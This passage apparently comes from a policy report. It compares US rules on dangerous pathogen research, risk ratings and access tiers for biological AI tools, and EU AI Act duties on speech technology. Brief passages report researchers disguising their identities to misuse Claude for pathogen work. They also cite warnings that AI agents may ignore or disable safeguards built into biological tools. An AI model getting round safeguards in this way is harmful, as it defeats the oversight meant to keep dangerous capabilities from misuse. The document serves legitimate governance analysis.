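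In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In March 2012 it reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to six to do the same for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

The board changed its mind for several reasons. The revised papers explained the risks more clearly, and Fouchier had pointed out that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. Most members came to think the details would not immediately help anyone do harm and might help people who monitor bird flu. The board had also hoped to have the missing details shared privately with health officials and flu researchers, but nobody had found a practical way to do this.

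Six board members read the same revised paper by Fouchier and still voted against publishing it in full, so more information did not settle the disagreement. The board also took up the problem very late, after the teams had made the viruses and other scientists had heard about them. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work until January 2013 to allow time for debate. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released new rules the following month.

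### Lists of agents and lists of effects

Since 2012, federal officials have tried to catch such work before it begins. The table shows how they decided what to review.

| Year | Research covered | What officials required |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Work with any of 15 listed germs and toxins that could have one of seven effects | Review by the agency paying for it |
| 2014 | The same germs, toxins and effects | Review by the university or other institution as well |
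| 2017 | Work expected to create, transfer or use enhanced germs that could cause a pandemic | Review by a government department before funding |
| 2024 | A longer list of germs and toxins combined with a list of effects, plus work that makes any germ more likely to cause a pandemic | Review by the institution and the funder, and by the funder's department for pandemic risks |
| 2026 | Work with any germ or toxin that could have one of seven outcomes and serious consequences for society | No federal funding for dangerous work, and independent review of doubtful cases |

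Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, a project needed special review only if it matched both lists. A university could check the first list in seconds, and most biologists needed no further check because they did not work with anything on it. But the list included no coronaviruses, so the policies did not cover experiments that made a coronavirus more dangerous.

Officials could also disagree about an experiment's effects. The Congressional Research Service describes an NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which researchers gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins that other coronaviruses use to attach to cells. Some critics argued that the project should have fallen under a 2014 government pause on research that made certain viruses more dangerous. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly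 decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 policy applied.

The 2024 policy was meant to close such gaps. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus and found it clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). People who had to apply it were less impressed. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants said that key terms were undefined and that two institutions could read the same rules very differently. They were not a random sample, but they included many of the people who would have had to make the decisions.

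The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and published eight days later. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain of function means giving an organism a new or stronger ability, which is often harmless. Research counts as dangerous if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

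- making a germ or toxin more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more vulnerable to it
- recreating one that has been eradicated or has died out

These are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The government dropped the list of 15 germs and toxins, and banned the most dangerous work instead of reviewing it. Research must also meet a second condition, that it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a disease that ruins farmers. Research that changes which species a harmless virus can infect would probably not meet this condition.

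The policy also creates a category of "potential" dangerous research, which covers work that experts in the field think has a "non-trivial likelihood" of leading to one of the outcomes. If they consider the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely, the work falls outside the category. The government gives no percentage for either "substantial risk" or "non-trivial likelihood".

### Following a proposal through review

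Suppose a university researcher wants federal money to study how tuberculosis bacteria survive a common antibiotic. Before applying, she has to decide whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous and confirm her decision in writing. An official at her university must certify that the application is accurate.

She thinks the experiments might produce bacteria that resist treatment, so she takes the proposal to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. She and the committee write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits, which goes to the funding agency with the proposal.

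If the agency is interested, she and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan has to change the experiment so that it won't become dangerous research; better locks or training alone are not enough. For example, she might switch to a weakened strain that cannot cause disease.

The agency sends the assessment and plan to a new independent review body, whose members include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days where feasible, or within 30 days in an emergency or when national security requires it. It can recommend funding only if it concludes that the project is not dangerous research. The funding agency then decides whether to fund the project.

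Once the researcher has the money, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If the risk rises, she has to stop and ask whether the plan needs to change. If she finds that the work may now count as dangerous, perhaps because the bacteria have become resistant to several drugs, she must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise or report such a change, she and the university could lose their current funding and up to five years of future federal money for biology.

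Most researchers will state that their work falls into neither category and will never go through these steps. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of those statements each year. If it audited a full quarter, chosen at random, someone who made one false statement a year would have a 42% chance of escaping audit for three years (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The audits should discourage lying, but they are less likely to prevent mistakes by researchers who don't realise the policy covers their work.

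### Objections to the policy and the case for it

Many scientists object to how much the policy could cover. The American Society for Microbiology complained that the definitions are broad, the penalties high and the line between "dangerous" and "potential" unclear (ASM (2026)). *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease (Reardon (2026)). Lipsitch told Reardon that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. He wants tight controls and had praised the 2024 policy for its clarity, so his doubts are harder to dismiss as a dislike of regulation.

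NIH had already shown how a broad definition could go wrong. In 2025 it suspended about 40 projects under the president's order, and an NIH official had flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among those suspended. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it with antibiotics, so it is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, adds that some suspended projects studied antibodies and did not directly use germs. Reason (2025) reports that even critics of gain-of-function research found fault with the list.

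Gronvall also points out that researchers do experiments because they don't know what will happen. The duty to stop and report deals with part of this problem, since a researcher can report a surprising result without having predicted it. But the government can punish a researcher who fails to recognise such a result, which gives cautious people a reason to avoid the whole subject.

The policy's defenders think some experiments are too dangerous to fund, whatever scientists might learn from them. NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) writes in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that such work can endanger American lives and that preventing it is a collective responsibility. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, argues in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that one clear standard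 has replaced several complex and subjective ones, and that an independent body will judge projects impartially. Vaccines and treatments remain eligible for funding.

The claim of clarity is weak, because "significant negative societal consequences" leaves at least as much room for judgement as the terms that confused the 2024 workshop. Detailed guidance from the agencies could remove some of this ambiguity. The case for independence is much stronger. Bhattacharya argued in The Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work. An agency that has chosen a project has an obvious reason to think it safe, which the new body doesn't share.

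Scientists and officials also lack the evidence to tell whether the ban prevents more harm than it causes. According to the Congressional Research Service, no single database collects laboratory accidents, and some never become known outside the institution where they happened. Even from a complete record, officials might learn little about the worst risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment has a one in 10,000 chance of starting an outbreak that kills a million people. The average toll is 100 deaths per experiment, but a government could watch thousands of such experiments without seeing one outbreak. Voice-cloning fraud consists of many smaller harms, so developers and police can learn from the first cases, and reviewing every model before release is less necessary.

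### Sorting AI models by what they could bring about

The 2012 list of germs resembles a rule based on modality. Both are quick to check but can miss hazards. The list left out coronaviruses, and a rule for synthesisers would leave out speaker recognition. Biology's list of effects corresponds to a list of functions, such as imitating a particular person, identifying a speaker or making a population's calls searchable.

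The second condition in the 2026 policy is also useful for AI. A model that restores a patient's voice and one that helps a fraudster imitate someone's daughter have the same function, so a reviewer has to ask who will use the model and how much harm they could do. Those are the hardest questions to answer, as the argument over tuberculosis shows. American officials found lists too narrow, but scientists now find the broader test too vague. AI reviewers could use a short list of functions to decide which models to examine, then consider users and consequences during the examination. The developer of an ordinary dictation app would then know at once that the app needed no special permission.

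Like the tuberculosis project, a model can change class during development, as GPT-4o did when it imitated users' voices in testing. A duty to halt and report works while the developer still controls the model, but is too late once other people have copies, as happened with VibeVoice.

The exemption for computer work does not suit speech models. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher may build software that designs new germs if the work does not involve a country, institution or person on the government's list of foreign "entities of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous germ, and it leaves the software itself to other schemes, including those that sort biological AI tools by risk. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, a new group of officials will monitor AI in biology.

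The exemption makes some sense for biology because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone turns it into a living thing, and other people can intervene at that stage. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined a call for laws requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Voice cloning has no such stage, because the sound file itself deceives the victim.

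### Where biology is a poor model for AI

The US government pays for so much biology research that a university dependent on federal grants can hardly refuse its policy. Such a university must report potentially dangerous work even when the work is funded by others. But the policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to follow similar rules, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous work. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

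For AI the gap would be far larger, because companies such as OpenAI and Mistral pay for their models with investors' and customers' money. A government could make review a condition of its contracts, which might influence a company that sells to the state but would not affect a small developer that gives away a voice cloner.

Laws can cover more research than conditions on grants can. American laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, regardless of who funds their work, and in 2023 the register covered 226 organisations and 8,599 people. In 2012 the Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. A similar law for AI could cover every developer in a country, but it would probably need clearer definitions than a funding policy, because a company should be able to tell whether it is breaking the law. The National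 Research Council recognised in 2004 that regulating researchers in only one country has little effect when the tools and knowledge are available everywhere.

Publishing a biology paper also differs from releasing a working model in what misuse requires. To misuse the H5N1 papers, a reader would have needed a suitable laboratory, materials and years of training, but someone who downloads a voice cloner needs only an ordinary computer. The advisory board first recommended publishing the H5N1 findings without the method, whereas Meta published Voicebox's method and withheld the working model.

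Hosted access lets AI developers share a model with only the people who need it, an option the advisory board lacked in 2012. Reviewers could therefore approve hosted access while refusing open weights, rather than choose between full publication and secrecy.

The time review takes would be a bigger problem. A review of up to 90 days is tolerable for a biology project that lasts several years, but developers of speech models may release a new version every few months. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told the US Senate that policy rarely keeps pace with science, and called for flexible oversight. Limiting review to models that imitate or identify people would reduce the number of cases. Review could still delay a small company more than a large one with lawyers and several products to sell in the meantime.

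Expert reviewers will also disagree about AI. They did in September 2026, after Anthropic reported that researchers had disguised their identities and tried to use its Claude models to plan experiments on bird flu and other diseases. Some security experts were alarmed, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a biosecurity newsletter. The virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work looked like ordinary virology. They disagreed about the same cases, even though biologists have had two decades of practice at separating dangerous research from the rest.

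Even so, AI companies could adopt biology's independent review without waiting for experts to agree. Bhattacharya wanted funding agencies to stop judging the safety of their own projects, which is what a developer does when it decides whether its own voice cloner is safe to publish. Rasmussen (2026), a virologist, points out in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, a satire aimed at AI companies, that her own field must follow institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules.

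Independent reviewers would be more persuasive if they published their reasons. Under the 2017 policy, the US health department did not release its advisers' assessments or say how many proposals were withdrawn after it sent them for review. This secrecy was partly excusable, because readers can learn how to do an experiment from a detailed explanation of why it is dangerous. The new review body must name its members and report on its recommendations every year, but it may leave out sensitive information. Reviewers of a voice cloner could be much more open, because publishing how many listeners the clones deceived and which safeguards failed would not help anyone build a better cloner.

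## How biological AI tools are sorted by risk

The people who drew up schemes for sorting biological AI tools by risk found that some of the most worrying tools are predictive. Developers sometimes argue that predictive models are safer than models that design new molecules or organisms, because software that predicts how a virus will behave, like software that transcribes speech, doesn't make anything that could hurt someone. The US research policy of July 2026 leaves most such software to those other schemes.

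### Tools that predict and tools that design

Biologists write DNA and proteins as strings of letters, so a model can learn from them much as a language model learns from text. A predictive tool takes in such a string and estimates a property of the molecule. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts a protein's shape, which can help chemists find a drug that fits it.

A design tool generates a new sequence that should have the properties the user wants. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes using the model of that name to create a fluorescent protein that differs from its closest natural relative at 96 of 229 positions. ESM3 can also predict the properties of existing proteins, so it belongs to both groups.

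*Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* presents two models whose training data include human viruses. It argues that they pose much less risk than models that generate genomes, because they only turn sequences into numbers for later analysis. They do leave more of the work to the user, but a predictive tool can also guide design, and the more accurate its predictions are, the less the user needs a design tool. For example, a chemist who wants an enzyme that digests plastic could list thousands of candidates and use a predictive tool to pick the most promising, instead of asking a design tool for one.

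Google DeepMind has also limited a predictive tool. Its AlphaFold 3 web server does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*.

### The Global Risk Index

In September 2025, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which covers eight kinds of tool.

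| Kind of tool | What people use it for | Predicts or designs |
|---|---|---|
| Viral vector design | Adapting viruses to carry gene therapies into cells | Mostly designs |
| Protein engineering | Improving enzymes and antibodies, or inventing new ones | Mostly designs |
| Small biomolecule design | Proposing new drugs | Mostly designs |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Editing DNA or writing new stretches of it | Mostly designs |
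| Pathogen property prediction | Estimating how dangerous a germ is or which drugs it resists | Predicts |
| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | Estimating how a germ interacts with the species it infects | Predicts |
| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Finding good targets for a vaccine | Both |
| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Planning experiments and running laboratory equipment | Both |

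*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) identified 1,131 tools from 76 countries, including 890 from the scientific literature, 196 from asking experts and 45 from targeted searches. It shortlisted 367 that might be among the most advanced, then selected 57 that covered a wide range of tasks, designs and possible misuses. It gave each of the 57 a combined score for how much its abilities could help someone cause harm, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

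RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 finalist tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Red tools made up 23% of the finalists, but their share among all biological tools is probably much lower, because the finalists were chosen for being advanced.

Zakaria also reports that over 60% of the 13 Red tools are open source. That is almost certainly eight tools (61.5%), since nine would be 69%. If one tool's open-source status changed, the share would move by nearly eight percentage points, but the figure still suggests that developers don't guard the riskiest tools more closely than others. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that about 58% of the biological models in its survey came with open code for running them, though this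 is a looser test of openness. Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguards, as did 1.4% of those that were not large language models.

RAND says several Red tools can do things such as predict which mutations might help a pandemic germ escape people's immunity. Health officials want the same predictions. EvolutionaryScale says BioNTech and InstaDeep trained an ESM model further on COVID virus proteins and used it to look for dangerous variants, and that it flagged all 16 "variants of concern" before the World Health Organization designated them. Early warnings like this give vaccine makers more time, but a forecast of which mutations will defeat a vaccine would also help someone who wants to defeat it, so a tool can be a high concern even if it never designs anything.

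Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the finalists. Publishing the names would have given malicious readers a guide to the most useful tools. But without them, outside biologists can't check the ratings, and a developer can't compare a new tool with one the team has already scored.

### Four risk levels and two ways of giving access

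The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, has proposed rules for what developers should do once they know how risky a tool is. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) divides tools into four levels and sets different conditions for downloading the full model and for using it through an API.

| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use the API |
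|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of many organisms whose results nobody has tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one gene-therapy virus to get past existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
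| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous germs and checked against new laboratory measurements of their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A developer that offers a tool only through an API can apply the conditions for the next lower risk level, because it can still notice an unusual pattern of requests or refuse a request involving a dangerous pathogen.

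The developer of the protein-interaction model at level 1 compares it with a list of possible misuses for that kind of tool, then considers what might raise the risk, such as new experimental data, an ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, or predictions that work across many organisms. If nothing causes concern, the developer can publish the code, data and weights under a standard open licence, and users don't have to give their names.

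Access to the level 4 model works very differently. Suppose a vaccine researcher wants to use it through an API to see which variants of a virus might matter next winter. The host checks her email address and university affiliation, then confirms who she is by video call or from an identity document. It also looks for publications or other evidence that she works in science, and asks why she needs the tool. If she wants the weights, she must also document a particular project, perhaps with a grant letter, and the host may contact a colleague who knows about it. The licence should forbid her to share the model.

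The level 1 model makes predictions rather than designs, and the level 4 model, as Carter and Butchello describe it, doesn't have to produce designs either. The level 3 model produces designs but ranks below the level 4 model, partly because it is unlikely to work on other viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) follows a similar principle, basing its tiers on how a tool's abilities, availability and possible consequences interact. It places protein design in a moderate tier and says that the risk depends on context.

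### The industry's narrower focus

Some AI companies pay more attention to design. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026) focuses on tools that materially help to design, engineer or optimise something biological, plan experiments, or build further tools. It excludes many defensive and analytic tools, including those for "benign classification, interpretation, or quality control".

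The forum excludes only "many" analytic tools, so some predictive tools may still need review. For example, a model that predicts immune escape could well contribute to optimising a virus. Before the exclusion can apply, a developer also has to decide which classification is benign, and would need something like the Global Risk Index or Carter and Butchello's levels to do so.

The forum is mainly concerned with AI agents, language models that can plan a task and operate other software. Many biological tools are hard to use without training in both biology and computing, which keeps some people from misusing them. RAND recently tested whether agents could choose suitable tools and carry out simple tasks with two of them, ESM3 and the immune-evasion predictor EVEscape. The forum concludes from recent tests that agents can already manage some of these early steps.

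An agent could pass a predictive tool's results to a design tool, and the combination might be riskier than either tool's rating suggests. Any scheme that rates tools separately has this problem. The forum also warns that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into a single tool. It recommends limits in several places, including the agent, the service that runs it and the companies that make synthetic DNA.

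### What developers left out of Evo 2 and ESM3

Some developers of biological tools filter their training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text models. Evo 2, a model from the American non-profit Arc Institute, predicts the effects of mutations and generates new DNA sequences. Arc trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all branches of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Arc left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect only bacteria.

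Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that the model became worse at predictions about human viruses. When testers tried to make it generate proteins from viruses that cause disease, the results were "effectively random". The model was still useful for designing viruses that attack bacteria, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. After it was trained further on such viruses, 16 of its 285 tested designs spread and stopped the target bacteria from growing, without affecting unrelated strains.

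EvolutionaryScale did something similar with ESM3-open, the small version of ESM3 that it published for download. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes 2025) reports that the company removed 10.6 million protein sequences from the training data that resembled proteins found only in viruses, or proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous germs and toxins. The company also deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords that users could have given the model, because they related to viruses or toxins.

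The company then compared ESM3-open with a model of the same size trained without the filter. In one test, each model ranked mutations by how well a protein would still work, and the researchers compared that order with laboratory measurements. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for n mutations without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a mutation's predicted and measured rank. A score of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and a score near 0 means the prediction is no better than a random order.

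| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking mutations in viral proteins (average of 28 datasets) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Ranking mutations in other proteins (average of 189 datasets) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Predicting the shapes of viral proteins (a different score, where 1 is best) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The filter hardly affected the model's performance on other proteins. On viral mutations, the model did only about as well as a simple table of how readily one amino acid replaces another, so it had learned almost nothing specific about those viruses. But it predicted the shapes of viral proteins nearly as well as it did without the filter. A developer that measured only one of these abilities would misjudge what the filter had achieved.

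The filter may also have prevented less harm than the fall from 0.28 to 0.17 suggests, because even the unfiltered model did worse on viral mutations than an older statistical method. EvolutionaryScale asked outside scientists to review the model and its risk tests before release, and they all agreed that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

Excluding viral data mostly hurts virologists. A model with little information about viral mutations is a poor starting point for early warning systems like the one BioNTech and InstaDeep produced. Arc's exclusion also covered viruses of crops and farm animals, so it affects plant scientists and vets whose work has little to do with human pandemics. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a virology model called LucaVirus, says that biosafety concerns and technical problems have limited the use of large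 biological models in the field. Excluding data also doesn't guarantee that a published model will continue to lack an ability, because other people may be able to restore some of it.

### Restricting new data

Arc and EvolutionaryScale each had to decide for themselves what to exclude. Jassi Pannu, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, complained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there was "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks". She helped develop a proposal for such guidance, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them.

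| Level | Data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of who used the data |
| 2 | Data on traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
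| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the known natural forms of a possible pandemic virus | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, the data would stay in a "trusted research environment", a secure system where scientists run their own code. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and scientists could not take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY, but such systems have not yet had to support training very large models.

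The rules would cover only new data, so sequences already on the internet would stay there. They would also exempt data on any germ causing a serious outbreak, because scientists would need to share it quickly. This exception is sensible, but nobody could withdraw the data after the outbreak.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants, which would require a new law in the United States. In return, developers could publish more models openly, because the data needed to make those models dangerous would be harder to get.

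The proposal assumes that a model needs data about a trait, such as how easily a virus spreads, to predict it well. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models using only genetic sequences already predict how well viruses survive and reproduce. If future models can infer more from sequences, the levels would need revising.

### Expert judgement, unequal access and uncertain benefits

These schemes all depend on experts' opinions about what a tool might help someone do. Carter and Butchello say there is no established best practice for assigning risk levels. The developers and funders they interviewed had often judged risks case by case, with little guidance.

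Evo 2 shows how hard it can be to assign a level. When Arc released it in February 2025, it resembled the level 2 example, a general model of many organisms without laboratory tests. By September, researchers had made working viruses from Evo designs. Carter and Butchello count laboratory-tested new designs as a reason for a higher level and viruses missing from the training data as a reason for a lower one, so two competent reviewers could easily disagree about Evo 2. A higher rating at that point would also have come too late to restrict the weights, which Arc had already published. Arc has since counted more than 100,000 downloads from Hugging Face.

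Some developers have rated their own models. *Protein Set Transformer* describes its model as low-risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. That is relevant, but outsiders might want to know what the model can do with that 0.2%. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, had its own safety team assess its newer ESM models before releasing them in May 2026, according to *ESMC 6B*.

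Checks on users can be unfair even when reviewers rate the tool correctly. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, especially in the Global South. A scientist at a small laboratory in Malawi may have no institutional email address and few publications, even though the tool is meant for work like hers on a local outbreak. Some of the experts they interviewed wanted people, rather than automatic checks, to make these decisions flexibly. Human review costs money that small developers often lack.

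An API could also help the same scientist, because she would not need powerful computers or the skill to set up the model herself. But she would depend on a foreign host. Some interviewees thought international users might hesitate to join a platform run by the US government, and one said scientists might fear funding cuts or intimidation if they revealed their research interests.

Whether these burdens are worthwhile depends on how much the tools would help an attacker, which researchers disagree about. *Position*, a workshop paper in favour of restricted release, argues that only a small community of researchers has a legitimate need for advanced biological models, while open release lowers the skill and resources an attacker needs. Sceptics can cite a 2024 RAND experiment, summarised in EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, in which twelve teams each spent 80 hours planning a biological attack.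 The plans of teams with AI help were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet.

That experiment is weak evidence about the tools in the index. It tested chatbots, which were much less capable in 2024 than they are now, and with only 12 teams it could have missed a moderate effect. The opposing evidence is also indirect. Zakaria cites working viruses made from AI designs and a Microsoft study, which led to better screening after AI-generated sequences got past DNA companies' software. Both show what skilled scientists can achieve with good equipment, but they don't measure how much a predictive tool would help someone with less skill.

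Researchers could measure this more directly by giving people with different levels of training a harmless task, such as improving an enzyme, and comparing their laboratory results with and without the tools. Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools. The Red ratings are enough to decide which tools to test first, but a developer would need the test results to know whether withholding a tool protects anyone.

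## How the law treats recognition and synthesis

The European Union's AI Act ranks the hazards of speech technology in almost the opposite order from OpenAI and Microsoft, which published transcription models and held back voice cloning. The Act bans some uses of software that identifies people or infers their emotions and treats most other such uses as high-risk, while its main requirement for synthetic speech is a mark or label. The rankings differ partly because developers worry about what a stranger might do with a published model, whereas European lawmakers were thinking of police forces and employers, whose targets often can't refuse.

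### What the AI Act bans, inspects and labels

| What the system does | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies people live in public places for the police | Ban with narrow exceptions, Article 5(1)(h) | 2 February 2025 |
| Infers the emotions of workers or students from faces or voices | Ban except for medical or safety reasons, Article 5(1)(f) | 2 February 2025 |
| Identifies people at a distance, or infers emotions, in other settings | High-risk, Annex III, point 1 | 2 December 2027 |
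| Makes realistic sexual images, video or audio of a real person without consent | Ban, Article 5(1)(ba) | 2 December 2026 |
| Produces synthetic speech | Machine-readable mark, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Produces deepfakes, meaning realistic imitations of people or events | Label from the person or company using the system, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 |
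| Transcribes speech | No specific duty | |

Several of these dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III by 16 months because technical standards and national inspection bodies weren't ready. Stricter rules carry larger maximum fines. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, lists a maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover for a banned practice. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists a maximum of €15 million or 3% for breaking the labelling rules.

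The ban on live identification covers voices as well as faces, so police could not normally use microphones in a station to identify passers-by. *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* lists the exceptions, which include a foreseeable terrorist threat and the search for a suspect in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The ban on inferring emotions depends on whose emotions are being inferred. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives call centres that track their employees' anger as an example of a banned practice. But *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, from the law firm CMS, lists call centres that track their customers' emotions among the practices the ban does not cover. A call centre can therefore be allowed to run a program on the customer's voice but not on the employee's, even on the same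 call.

Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Annex III leaves out systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, so these duties do not apply to a bank that checks a caller's voice against one account, or to a cloning service that checks whether a consent recording and a voice sample come from the same speaker.

The law's stricter rules will take effect slowly. A company that puts a voice-identification system on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if it later changes the design significantly. However, if the system is meant for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030.

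The Omnibus also contains a list of codes for inspection bodies. These bodies must state which biometric functions they are qualified to assess, such as remote identification or emotion recognition, and which technologies they understand, such as audio, text or images. A system's function, not its modality, determines whether it needs inspection, but modality helps determine who is competent to inspect it.

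These laws hardly mention transcription. The Act strictly regulates working out who is speaking or how they feel, but it has no rule against turning millions of calls into searchable text. It also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have covered a European equivalent of Unit 8200's archive. People in Europe have to rely on data-protection law and limits on interception instead.

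### Who has to mark a synthetic voice

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides disclosure duties between providers, who offer an AI system under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. The provider of a speech synthesiser has to mark its output as artificial in a form that software can read. A deployer who publishes a deepfake has to tell listeners that the audio is artificial, in a way they can notice without special tools. Both duties apply to preset voices as well as clones, though a preset voice reading an audiobook would rarely count as a deepfake.

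The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains how the transparency duties should work. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* notes that the final version came out less than two weeks before the duties took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities will probably follow them until a court disagrees.

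The mark must be detectable by the time a person is first exposed to the content. The European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment someone opens a detection tool to check where the content came from. A provider can therefore fully meet the duty without helping someone in the middle of a scam call.

A separate duty in Article 50(1) might help more. Providers must design systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The guidelines extend this to AI agents, which should also disclose whom they are acting for. An automated caller like the experimental ViKing system would have to say that it is AI even if it used a preset voice. Honest companies will comply, and people may come to expect the disclosure, but fraudsters will leave it out.

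The guidelines list automated transcription among the tools that don't interact with people, so Article 50(1) does not cover it. Transcripts are AI-generated text, but they probably don't need a mark under Article 50(2), because that duty has an exception for systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The exception is hard to apply when Whisper invents sentences, since these can change the meaning of what was said.

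Private users don't have to label deepfakes, even if they post them on social media. The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity, so on a literal reading a full-time fraudster is a professional deployer and would have to label his fake calls.

The largest gap concerns published weights. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but the European Commission does not count a model on its own as a system. A developer that publishes only the weights of a voice cloner therefore has no duty to mark the cloner's output, although the guidelines encourage the developer to build in marking where feasible. The duty falls instead on each person who turns the weights into a product, and someone who runs the model at home for private use has none. If the developer also runs a public demonstration, the demonstration probably does count as a system.

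Microsoft asked people to use VibeVoice-TTS only for research, and the Act exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research. But the exemption ends once somebody puts the system into service for another purpose, so a research-only clause in a licence would not exempt a company whose app speaks to customers.

### What counts as a general-purpose model

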